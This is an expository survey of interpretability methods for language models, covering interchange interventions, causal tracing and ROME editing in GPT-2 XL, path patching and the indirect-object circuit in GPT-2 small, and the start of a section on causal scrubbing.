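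*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes BERT's representation of these relations as partial and proposes completing it by training on interchange interventions. In the digit example, the network would learn to answer 12 after the swap as well as 6 before it. A Stanford AI Lab blog post defines the accompanying measure, interchange intervention accuracy, as how often the network gives the algorithm's answer after a swap. A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still score poorly if it doesn't reach its answers the way the algorithm does.

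### Importance and content

The digit example shows the difference between measuring a component's importance, as mediation analysis does, and testing its content. Patching a neuron that holds x + y changes the output from 6 to 12, and patching one that holds the total changes it to 15. Ranking the neurons by effect size would put the neuron holding the total first, but wouldn't reveal which sum each one holds.

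Geiger and colleagues make the same point about integrated gradients, a method that gives each part of a network a score for its contribution to the output. They construct a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2, with 3 + 4 in one neuron and 5 + 2 in another. Both neurons receive a score of 7. Swapping in each neuron's value from an input that differs only in the first two numbers would distinguish them.

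The two aims overlap in practice. Vig and colleagues edited only the gender of a word, so a neuron with a large indirect effect had to carry information related to gender, but they did not need a theory of how the model uses that information. Mueller and colleagues count this as an advantage of searching through all components, since the search can find something nobody expected. An interchange intervention can only confirm or reject a proposed algorithm at a chosen location.

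### Can the test be too easy?

The early studies copied whole vectors. But in many models, a piece of information is spread over several neurons that also carry other information. Later researchers therefore transform the vector into new coordinates with a reversible function, swap some of those coordinates, and transform the result back. They train this function, called an alignment map, to make the network match the algorithm as often as possible. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations.

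Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm. They also trained powerful maps on language models with random weights, and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the task of identifying the indirect object of a sentence. These models can't do the task, so the match isn't evidence of how they work. A flexible enough tool can supply the structure it is supposed to detect, as happens when probes memorise random labels.

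Restricting the maps to linear functions avoids the problem, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. However, some studies have found that models encode some information non-linearly, and a linear map could miss it. There is no principled rule for how complex a map may be, which is the dilemma in their title. They also found that simpler maps become sufficient for a perfect match as a language model trains. This suggests a partial remedy: running the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the match is due to the map.

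The objection does not apply in this form to the 2020 and 2021 studies, which used no trained map. However, the researchers could still choose the location and select the subset of examples after seeing the results. The 2021 paper included two comparison models, the LSTM and a BERT not trained on the task, and neither showed the structure found in the trained BERT.

### One operation, several names

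Researchers were already replacing internal states before either group named its method. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) studied a recurrent network that translates commands such as "jump opposite left" into sequences of actions. The network compresses each command into a single vector. They found that a sum of vectors, one for each word in its role, closely approximates it. When they replaced the original vector with this sum, the network still produced the right actions in 94.83% of cases.

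They then subtracted the vector for "opposite" and added the one for "around". If the sum described the network correctly, the network should now produce the actions for "jump around left". Such replacements produced the expected output with high accuracy, even when several were made in a row. Soulos and colleagues called this "constituent surgery". As in an interchange intervention, they knew in advance what the output should be, but they calculated the new vector from a formula instead of recording it in another run. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, an intervention can also use zero, a distorted copy or a constructed vector as the replacement, but it is an interchange only if the value comes from another actual input.

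The later names also reflect what researchers wanted to find out. "Causal mediation analysis" came from statistics, and "interchange intervention" came from comparing a network with an algorithm. "Causal tracing", "path patching" and "causal scrubbing" appeared from 2022 onward. The procedures they name differ in how the replacement, or the route it affects, is chosen.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, describe all of these in one language:

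- **Activation patching** is a simple interchange intervention, like the swap in the digit example.
- **Causal mediation** tests an algorithm with three variables in a chain: input, mediator and output. In such a chain the input acts only through the mediator, so a component fits exactly only if it carries the whole effect.
- **Path patching** is a recursive interchange intervention, in which the replacement value comes from a run that the researcher has already patched.

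Mueller and colleagues' survey instead unifies the field by starting from causal mediation, and it lists the 2021 study by Geiger's group among the searches for mediators. Both accounts describe the same intervention on the network, but causal mediation compares the result with the unpatched output, while the other account compares it with the output of an algorithm. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues returned to comparing with the unpatched output when they used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts.

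## Factual recall in GPT-2 XL: causal tracing, 2022

Given the words "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of", GPT-2 XL predicts "soccer". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the internal states that carry the information behind such answers, and also tried to change single facts by editing the model's weights at the place they found. They first titled their paper *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* and later renamed it *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

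Unlike Vig and colleagues, Meng and colleagues corrupted the input and then looked for clean states that would restore the output when copied in. Researchers now call this denoising, and they call the reverse, copying corrupted values into a clean run, noising.

### The procedure

Causal tracing takes four steps:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of". The researcher stores the hidden state (the residual stream vector) at every token after every layer, and records the probability of "soccer".
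2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of all the tokens in the subject's name, "Megan Rapinoe", and records the probability of "soccer" again. The other words stay as they are.
3. In the patched run, the name is still noisy, but the researcher overwrites one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with its clean value.
4. The researcher repeats step 3 for every combination of token and layer, and plots the results as a grid.

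Two differences in probability summarise the outcome:

total effect = P_clean("soccer") − P_corrupted("soccer")

indirect effect = P_patched("soccer") − P_corrupted("soccer")

Meng and colleagues drew the noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. They used 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, and repeated each one with ten draws of noise. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt has 480 hidden states to restore, and restoring each of them under all ten draws takes 4,800 patched runs.

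### Two sites

The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted ones. Meng and colleagues report the average total effect as 18.6 percentage points. The average indirect effects peaked at these places:

| Restored activations | Token | Layer of the peak | Average indirect effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last token of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
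| MLP outputs, ten layers | Last token of the subject | 17 (centre) | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last token of the subject | not given | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last token of the prompt | 32 (centre) | 8.0 |

The last figure is the difference between the paper's 16.5% for these patched runs and 8.47% for the corrupted runs. The 8.7-point figure for hidden states is less certain. The paper's appendix gives an average probability of 15.0% after restoring the state at layer 15, which would make the effect about 6.5 points. The 15.0% may be a copying error, because the appendix gives the same number for the MLPs, where it is consistent with the reported effect.

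Strong effects at the end of the prompt were expected, since the model computes its prediction there. The new finding was the earlier site, at the last token of the subject. The model has not yet processed "plays the sport of" at that token, but restoring a single clean state there recovers nearly half of the lost probability.

Meng and colleagues used a different kind of patch for the MLP and attention figures. Restoring the output of one MLP or one attention layer had almost no effect, so they restored a window of ten neighbouring layers, about a fifth of the model. The window ran from four layers below a given layer to five above it, and they plotted the result at that layer. Hidden states needed no window because each one already contains everything that the earlier layers have added to the residual stream at that token.

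The best location also varies between prompts, which the averages don't show. When the researchers picked the best window of MLPs separately for each prompt, the probability rose to 23.6% on average, a gain of about 15 points. The best fixed location gave less than half that gain. Some of the gap must come from picking the highest of many noisy values, but individual traces in the paper also show real exceptions. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive state for the company's location is at "Mitsubishi", and for the maker of "Windows Media Player" it is at "Windows".

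### From traces to a theory of recall

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts while the model processes the last token of the subject. On this account, the MLPs receive a vector that identifies Megan Rapinoe and add what the model has learned about her. Attention in later layers then copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

The low attention figure at the subject and a further experiment both support this account. Meng and colleagues again restored hidden states at the last subject token, but held the outputs of all the MLPs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. The lower states therefore affect the output through the MLPs, whereas the higher ones already contain the MLPs' results. The transition occurs in the middle layers.

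Causal tracing gave similar results in GPT-2 Medium and Large, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers mattered more at the last subject token, and Meng and colleagues suggest that attention may play a larger part in storing facts in these models.

These experiments show that the middle-layer MLPs are necessary at the subject, but they may not be retrieving the fact there. Noise makes the name unrecognisable, so the model loses all the information that depends on it. Restoring a state could raise the probability of "soccer" by bringing back the sport itself, or by bringing back only the person's identity, which a later layer then uses to look up the sport.

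### Editing as confirmation

Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing facts the model had learned. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix in an MLP as a store of keys and values. The key is the vector the MLP computes for the subject, and the value is what the matrix returns for that key. ROME first searches for an output vector that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Rome" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. It then edits the matrix to return this vector for the Eiffel Tower's key, while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

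After this edit, GPT-J described the journey from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower as a train ride to Rome. Across 7,500 test edits in GPT-2 XL, the model preferred the new answer to the old one in 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at each layer and at different tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and those at layer 18, next to the centre of the MLP effect in the traces, carried over best to new wordings. When the researchers edited attention weights at the late site instead, the model repeated the new fact in the original wording but did not apply it elsewhere. They took the agreement between the edits and the traces as evidence that the traces had found where facts are stored.

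*But is it really in Rome?*, a LessWrong post, describes tests that show the limits of the Eiffel Tower edit. Asked for the famous tower in Rome, the edited model answered with the Colosseum, and it still named the Eiffel Tower as the famous tower in Paris. The edit took effect only when the prompt contained the subject's tokens. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the edits work in one direction, so the reversed statement requires a second edit. The post also points out that restoring ten layers at a time cannot show that a fact is in any one of them.

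### Noise, probability and windows

Many later studies adopted the procedure and three of its features: corrupting the prompt with noise instead of using a second prompt, measuring effects by probability, and patching windows of adjacent layers. Zhang and Nanda re-tested all three in 2023.

Noise is convenient because the experimenter does not need a second prompt of the same length and grammar. However, the noisy embeddings correspond to no real word, so the corrupted run may be off-distribution. Noise also provides no particular wrong answer to compare with the right one, whereas replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum" does. Meng and colleagues found that total effects were too small to trace when they used noise of one standard deviation instead of three. Two other kinds of noise, one matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, gave usable traces with smaller effects.

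In the first version of the paper, Meng and colleagues also used a second prompt as an alternative. They copied single hidden states from a sentence about Megan Rapinoe into one about the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal. This could change the model's prediction of his sport from basketball to soccer, and the strongest effects appeared at the same two sites.

Averaging raw probabilities gives the most weight to facts the model is confident about, since their probabilities can fall and recover the most. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead divides each indirect effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. It applies causal tracing to models that fill in masked text, and again finds an early site dominated by MLPs and a late one dominated by attention.

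Restoring a window of layers makes effects larger and can also move their peaks. A window centred on the first layer has no layers below it to restore, so it contains about half as many as a window centred on the fifth. Restoring more layers has a greater effect, which favours the fifth layer regardless of where the information is. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) varied the window size in GPT-J and found that the peaks for individual facts moved towards the first and last layers as the window shrank. They attribute this mainly to the cut-off windows at the edges.

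### Does tracing predict where an edit works?

Researchers soon used causal tracing to decide which layers to edit. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) reports that MEMIT, the successor to ROME, selected the layer with the highest average indirect effect and the layers just before it. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing helps with this choice.

Meng and colleagues had compared averages, finding that tracing effects and editing success both peaked in the middle layers. Both averages could peak there even if the two were unrelated for individual facts, for example if the middle layers were a good place to edit any fact. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing effects and editing success fact by fact. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit at layer 6 should work better for facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 than for facts stored elsewhere.

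They selected 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one, restoring windows of five MLP layers. For each layer they kept the largest effect at any token, as a fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. They then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact, separately at nine of the model's 28 layers, and scored every edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

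rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before).

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. For many facts, the tracing effect was strongest well outside layers 4 to 9. ROME and MEMIT usually edit layers 4 to 9, and edits there succeeded even for these facts.

Hase and colleagues also ran a regression, in which the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and both together 94.8%.

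The figures for ROME's rewrite score have a weakness. The average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation is the difference between the last layer and the rest. With nearly every edit succeeding, tracing had little left to predict. But it did hardly better where scores varied more:

| Editing task and score | Method | Variance explained by layer | By layer and tracing effect |
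|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact, original prompt | ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Insert a false fact, original prompt | Fine-tuning, one layer | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Insert a false fact, paraphrased prompts | ROME | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Fact Forcing, original prompt | Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

Paraphrases are the best check here because the choice of layer leaves over 70% of the variance unexplained. Causal tracing accounts for only 2.4 percentage points of that remaining variance.

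The last row comes from an attempt by Hase and colleagues to restore the connection between tracing and editing. They designed four new editing tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Fact Forcing, the task closest to causal tracing, requires the edit to make the model give the right answer even though the subject's embeddings are noisy. Its improvement of 3.2 points was the largest for rewrite scores in any combination of task and method.

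The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, for windows of ten layers, and when facts were located by setting activations to zero. Hase and colleagues considered that facts might be spread so widely that every layer holds a part of them. They therefore repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, but tracing still did not help in choosing which layer to edit. However, both datasets consist of short English prompts about simple relations, and GPT-J was the largest model tested.

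Only a few examples are available, but they suggest that a fact may not have one best layer for tracing to find. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring and editing facts in transformers, located the Eiffel Tower's city at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. Someone using tracing to pick one layer to edit would get a different answer for each wording. Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses its groups of layers by the average indirect effect on probability.

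### Where information is and where to intervene

Hase and colleagues do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. In their view, it shows where a model carries factual information while processing a prompt, whereas someone editing the model wants to know which weights to change to get a different answer. The answers can differ because each layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what the model has gathered in earlier or later ones. Hase and colleagues summarize the idea: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They see a difficulty with it, because rearranging a transformer's layers usually does great damage, which suggests that it matters where information enters.

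The first version of the paper by Meng and colleagues had already proposed something similar, that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, it makes sense that edits succeed across a range of layers. These successes fit the general claim about middle-layer MLPs, but they cannot confirm that tracing has found the layer that holds a particular fact. Tracing was more useful for choosing which token to edit. It pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME does work better on average, though Hase and colleagues note that nobody had checked this for individual facts.

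If the two questions are separate, the negative result doesn't count against causal tracing, but ROME's success also loses much of its value as evidence for causal tracing. ROME searches for a vector that produces the new answer, so its success shows that the chosen place can control the answer, which may be true of many other places.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, demonstrated this with a different behaviour, truthful answering, in a 7-billion-parameter model. An earlier study had used probes to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and had made answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each head's output. Doing the same at 16 random heads had much less effect, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special. Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set. Edits at the chosen heads worked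 about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but edits at the random heads were often just as good. They also edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. Five of these edits matched fine-tuning, and none of those five heads had a high probe accuracy.

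## Indirect objects in GPT-2 small: path patching, 2022

When a researcher restores a hidden state in causal tracing, the change can reach the output by every route from that state, so the size of the effect doesn't show which later components used the information. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) developed path patching to follow one route at a time. They used it to find a circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour.

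The behaviour is completing prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. "John", the subject, appears twice, so a simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, with names from a list of 100 and the first two names in either order. Across 100,000 examples, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's, or odds of about 35 to 1. GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases and gave it a mean probability of 49%.

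Despite these averages, the model fails consistently in a few cases. A 2024 post, *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, reports that the model preferred the wrong name in 1.348% of the roughly 9 million sentences that the templates allow in one name order. Many of the errors involved particular pairs of names. With Lisa as the subject and Katie as the indirect object, the mean logit difference was only 0.02.

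The companion post *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object* explains that the researchers chose the task largely because it is crisp and algorithmic. They call this "streetlight interpretability" and warn that the task probably doesn't show how hard other behaviours are to explain.

### Averaging over sentences with three names

To test whether a set of heads can do the task alone, Wang and colleagues knocked out all the other heads. Zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset. So they used mean ablation, taking the mean over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to".

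They computed this mean separately for each template, so it preserves what all sentences of that template share, including the grammar and the positions of the names. It removes the identity of the names and any sign that one of them is repeated.

In an earlier version of the work, the researchers knocked out heads by replacing their outputs with the average over the task's own sentences. The companion post explains that every such sentence repeats a name, so the average still indicated that a name was repeated, but not which one. Knocking out the heads that detect the repetition had little effect, because the average supplied much of what those heads normally contribute.

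### The four runs of path patching

Path patching measures how much one head, the sender, affects the output through its direct influence on a chosen later component, the receiver.

1. In the original run, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researcher stores the output of every head.
2. In the new run, the model reads the same sentence with three unrelated names. The researcher stores the sender's output.
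3. In the third run, the model reads the original sentence again. The researcher gives the sender its value from the new run and holds all other heads at their original values. Only the MLPs and the layer normalisation (a rescaling step) respond to the change. The researcher records the input that now arrives at the receiver.
4. In the last run, on the original sentence, the researcher overwrites only the receiver's input with the recorded value. Everything after the receiver responds as usual, and the researcher measures the logit difference.

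This is a form of noising, so if the logit difference falls, the path carried information the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

An invented example with three heads shows what the third run does. Head A outputs 5 in the original run and 1 in the new run. Head B doubles A's output. Head C adds the outputs of A and B to produce the model's answer.

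| Intervention | C receives from A | C receives from B | Answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 15 | – |
| Ordinary patch of A | 1 | 2 | 3 | −12 |
| Path from A directly to C | 1 | 10 | 11 | −4 |
| Path from A to B | 5 | 2 | 7 | −8 |

Ordinary activation patching gives the total effect of A, which is 12. Holding B at 10 isolates A's direct effect on C, which is 4. Choosing B as the receiver gives the remaining 8, the effect that passes through B. The two effects add up to the total here because the heads in this example only add and multiply by constants, unlike real heads.

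In this procedure, a route from one head to another counts as "direct" even if it passes through an MLP, because the MLPs are recomputed in the third run. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLPs when they built the circuit, though the task depends on them. Knocking out the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference, and knocking out all the others together lowered it to −1.1.

### Following the circuit back from the logits

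Wang and colleagues began their search at the output. They used each head in turn as the sender, at the last position in the sentence, and the final residual stream vector as the receiver. Only a few heads had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer and head, both counted from 0) sharply lowered the logit difference.

These three heads place 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average. To test whether the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the vector for a name, passed it through the weights that produce a head's output, and converted the result into logits. For all three heads, the name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. They called these heads "name mover heads".

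Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, so these heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer. They attend to names as the name mover heads do, but lower the logits of those names. Wang and colleagues speculated that these negative name movers hedge the model's predictions to limit its loss when it is wrong.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues later studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text in *Copy Suppression* (2023). After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the output remained. Its behaviour on indirect objects is therefore one case of a much more general function, which a search on a single task could not reveal.

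Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". A head sets its attention by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to. Using path patching with the name movers' queries as receivers, they identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched these paths, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called the four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject.

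"Interpretability in the Wild" used ordinary activation patching with altered sentences to learn what the S-inhibition heads pass on. Copying the heads' outputs from a sentence with other names in the same places lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Copying them from a sentence in which "Mary" and the first "John" were swapped lowered it to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". The position of the repeated name therefore matters more to the heads' effect than the name itself.

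The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affect their value vectors there. Two such heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Two others attend to "went", the word after the first "John", as induction heads do. Induction heads normally continue a repeated sequence by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. In this circuit they help to signal where the first "John" is, though Wang and colleagues leave open how. Induction heads depend on previous token heads, and the researchers found two of these by taking the induction heads' keys as receivers. Three more heads with less clear attention patterns affect the S-inhibition heads' keys.

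| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Connect the second "John" with the first |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Make the same connection through "went" |
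| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. Wang and colleagues report 1.1% because they count each head separately at every position in the sentence and include it only at the positions where it matters.

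*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) follows the same procedure as closely as possible in a deeper model and reports the same kind of circuit. The circuit's inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, which GPT-2 small doesn't have. In their 2023 audit, Zhang and Nanda repeated the search in GPT-2 small with ordinary activation patching.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the last class of heads in the table by accident. To check that they had not missed any name movers, they knocked out the three they knew of at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they ran path patching again with those three knocked out, heads that had contributed little before were now raising the logit of the correct name.

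They kept the eight strongest heads that did not already belong to another class. Only four of these behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the subject, and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. Both negative name movers hurt performance less than before, and head 10.7 began to improve it.

McDougall and colleagues explain the change in the negative heads. These heads suppress a name that earlier components have already predicted, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are removed. The two negative heads account for 39% of the compensation on this task, and the backup heads use a different mechanism.

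Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this compensation, because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. However, McDougall and colleagues report evidence of copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout is unlikely to explain all of the compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models of various sizes and families also compensate for lost heads on ordinary text, though imperfectly, since removing a head still caused a small but noticeable change in the logits.

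Backup heads are a serious problem for any search that patches one component at a time, because a head that does nothing until another fails shows no effect in the intact model. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore ablate each head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best ranking based on the intact model alone does so 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. They also found that removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times the total damage of removing them separately.

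### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. All three use F, the mean logit difference after mean-ablating everything outside the set of heads being tested. M is the full model and C is the circuit.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model. The gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's score of 3.56. A table in the paper's appendix gives a score of 2.62 for the whole circuit, which would be 74%. The percentage also depends on the ablation method. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured 96% for the same circuit with mean ablation and 64% with resample ablation.

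For comparison, Wang and colleagues assembled a circuit with half as many heads, 13, leaving out the backups, the negative name movers and the three heads with unclear attention patterns. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, this smaller circuit would be the better one, although it lacks components that the model demonstrably has.

**Completeness** is meant to catch such omissions. If the circuit C includes everything the model M uses, then removing the same heads from C and M should damage both equally. The score |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit's heads. The 13-head circuit fails this test when the name movers are removed, because the full model still has backup heads that the circuit lacks.

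A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The full circuit's scores were small when K was a random subset or a whole class of heads. They then searched for the worst cases by adding heads to K one at a time, and the score reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit failed this test about as badly as the 13-head version did. One of the subsets consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Because the worst subsets mix classes like this, it is hard to tell from them what the circuit lacks.

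**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to matter in at least one situation. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal makes its contribution visible. For example, after the other three S-inhibition heads are removed, also removing head 7.3 lowers the logit difference from 0.43 to 0.24. Every head passed, but the weakest two, backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, only moved it from 0.45 to 0.41, a change of about 1% of the original logit difference. The test is lenient because the researchers could pick a different set for each head.

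Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict correctly what would make the model fail. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. They inserted a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two halves of the prompt. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. With a control sentence that repeated the subject instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

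Zhang and colleagues later found that the 26-head circuit matches the model much better on correct answers than on errors. Under mean ablation, the circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Adding 63 more combinations of head and position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% in a separate test set and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit had left out much of what makes the model fail, but this omission barely affects an average over mostly correct answers.

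Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, question whether there is one circuit to find. They trained a search to select connections in GPT-2 that can do the task alone, and penalised it for reusing connections it had selected before. The search found two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. With either set alone, the model chose the right name every time. Chen and colleagues conclude that each set is one valid mechanism among many, and that neither is a backup, because each works without the other having to fail first. However, they evaluated each set with all other connections set to zero, which never happens when the model runs normally. Removing either set from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, even though over 90% of the other set was still in place. In the full model, therefore, one set cannot simply replace the other, and the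 few shared connections may matter a great deal.

### Claims stated as sets of paths

Wang and colleagues used path patching to search, one sender at a time. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues adapted it to test a complete claim. The researcher lists every path from input to output that supposedly matters for a behaviour, then feeds the original input to those paths and a different input to all the others. If the claim is right, the output should stay the same.

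Feeding two inputs to one network requires separating its paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their result to what they received:

output = f₁( f₀(x) + x ) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x occurs four times, once for each path. Numbering the occurrences gives

output = f₁( f₀(x₃) + x₂ ) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

To test the hypothesis that f₁ does not use what f₀ computes, a researcher can change x₃ and leave the other three alone. An ordinary patch of f₀ would also change x₁, so the output would shift even if the hypothesis were correct.

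The score compares the error of the claim with the error of a baseline claim that no path matters:

proportion explained = 1 − (mean change with the unimportant paths patched) / (mean change with all paths patched).

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure the size of the change on each example before averaging. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score compares two averages, so a circuit that is overconfident on some sentences and underconfident on others can look accurate. According to a comment under the companion post, a peer reviewer had raised the same issue.

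They applied the method to induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a language model can predict "athan" by induction. In the standard account, a previous token head marks "athan" as following "N", and an induction head at the second "N" finds this mark and copies "athan". For this experiment, the baseline claim was that the model's two induction heads don't matter at all. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues started from the standard account and added paths in three steps:

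| Paths in the claim | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 28.2% |
| Plus information about the same tokens that arrives through other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Plus matching on several preceding tokens instead of one | 55.2% |
| Plus one head's tendency to repeat tokens that often recur, without any match | 73.5% |

The standard account describes a real mechanism, but on ordinary text it covers less than a third of what these two heads do. Measuring the shortfall also let the researchers see when an addition to the account helped. They found the last addition by looking at the words the patched model predicted badly, many of which were names that had appeared earlier in the text.

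A comparison with causal tracing used prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 50-", with various numbers. GPT-2 small normally continues these with another number 88.1% of the time. This fell to 26.9% when all the heads received input corrupted with Gaussian noise, but stayed at 88.1% when they received input containing a different number. Noise also disrupts the heads that detect that a number is present, whereas swapping in a different number isolates the heads that use its value.

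A high score still doesn't mean a claim is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a behaviour decided by a majority vote among identical components. Any majority of them would explain the output perfectly, and the test would not reveal the rest. A good score on one set of inputs also doesn't guarantee a good score on others.

Both groups worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had also developed a stricter test called causal scrubbing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing, and the companion post recommends causal scrubbing as a more robust way to validate circuits than knocking out heads.

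## Resampling tests and automated circuit search, 2022 to 2024

Wang and colleagues chose each sender and receiver by hand and judged which effects were worth following. In late 2022, researchers began to automate these decisions, first to test explanations and then to find circuits.

### Causal scrubbing

An explanation of a model implies that some differences between inputs don't matter. If an attention head only checks whether a number is greater than 3, replacing its output for 5 with its output for 8 should not change the model's behavior. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests an explanation by making every replacement it allows.

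The researcher first writes the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the model. In the post's example, the input is three numbers. Part A supposedly checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks the second, and part D combines the two checks. Part C and the third number supposedly don't matter. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

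1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. For each part that matters, draw another input on which the matching step gives the same result. For part A, (8, 0, 4) would do, because 8 is also greater than 3. Then treat everything that feeds into that part in the same way.
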